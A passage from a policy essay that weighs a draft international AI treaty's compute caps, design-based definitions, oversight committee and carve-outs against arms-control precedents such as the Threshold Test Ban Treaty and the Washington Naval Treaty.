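Numerical caps are common in arms control. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the displacement of warships. Scher and colleagues value such caps because they prevent disputes over what qualitative words mean. The naval treaty is also a precedent for setting a cap below what countries already have, since its signatories had to scrap dozens of large ships.

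The history of the test ban suggests that exemptions based on purpose are hard to sustain. The 1974 treaty exempted nuclear explosions for peaceful uses, such as excavation. Two years later, the same countries signed a second treaty that limited each peaceful explosion to the same 150 kilotons, because builders could learn much the same things from a peaceful device as from a weapon. A large predictor poses a similar problem, because developers can use it as the starting point for an agent.

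Other treaties refer to design. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to blind people permanently. Because the phrase includes "one of their combat functions", a government can't defend a blinding laser by showing that it also dazzles sensors. An AI law could likewise cover training if one of its functions is to teach a system to act. The Non-Proliferation Treaty controls equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear material. In an AI law, the word "prepared" could cover a model built for another purpose and later adapted.

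Scher and colleagues rejected the laser protocol's approach for their own main prohibition because it doesn't try to prevent anyone from making a laser weapon by accident. Developers might create superintelligence without meaning to, so Article I forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. A limit on agents could fail in the same way, because a ban on systems "specifically designed" to pursue goals would not apply if next-token prediction produced a model that pursues them.

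### Objections to the draft

Much of the draft depends on a committee, the CTB, which would decide which techniques are approved and which research is dangerous. Phrases such as "significantly increase model capabilities" give it little guidance. Scher and colleagues respond by citing the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone created it and left a commission to decide what to release. They expect that someone will also have to make everyday decisions about what to restrict in AI.

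The answer is fair, but it raises two concerns. Scher and colleagues note that American courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. The CTB would also be accountable to only two governments. In the earlier version, carve-outs needed a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, so no single country could block one. Under the later text, the United States or China could, for reasons unrelated to safety, veto a carve-out for a medical predictor built in Brazil.

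Whitelists and compute caps also go out of date. A whitelist becomes too strict as new methods appear that it doesn't include, which suits drafters who want to stop progress but not a legislature that wants predictive science to continue. A compute cap instead becomes too lenient, because developers need less computation over time to reach the same level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year, so after three years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a later MIRI post from December 2025, suggests a much faster rate. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the prohibited level within a year by using 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, only slightly more than the monitoring threshold.

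Article VIII, which prohibits research to improve the algorithms, is the draft treaty's main measure meant to make the cap last longer. The paper calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but considers these necessary. The CTB could also propose new thresholds, and its Director-General could change them immediately for 30 days in an emergency. These powers make the cap more durable, but a predictor that was legal when its developer bought the chips could be illegal by the time training starts. A predictive exemption should let an approved run finish under the old rules unless monitoring reveals a specific danger.

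The objection that the cap applies regardless of a model's purpose is harder to answer. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier comparison of EU and US law used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, so the treaty would ban it even if its developer had trained it only on encyclopaedias. Scher and colleagues don't claim that every model above the cap is dangerous, and the treaty has carve-outs, but all their examples are narrow activities. A broad predictor would need approval under the Director-General's general power to allow whatever seems safe.

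MIRI does not appear to have changed these rules in 2026. Its *Summary*, published in May, repeats the three thresholds and the requirement that both American and Chinese inspectors approve monitored runs. It describes the carve-outs as covering specialised training, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes", which helps a general predictor no more than the earlier wording did. Under Article XIV, the CTB could update most definitions unless a Council member vetoed the change, while fundamental changes would need the Council's consensus. Adding predictive training to the whitelist would probably count as an update, but raising the cap for every predictor might well count as a fundamental change.
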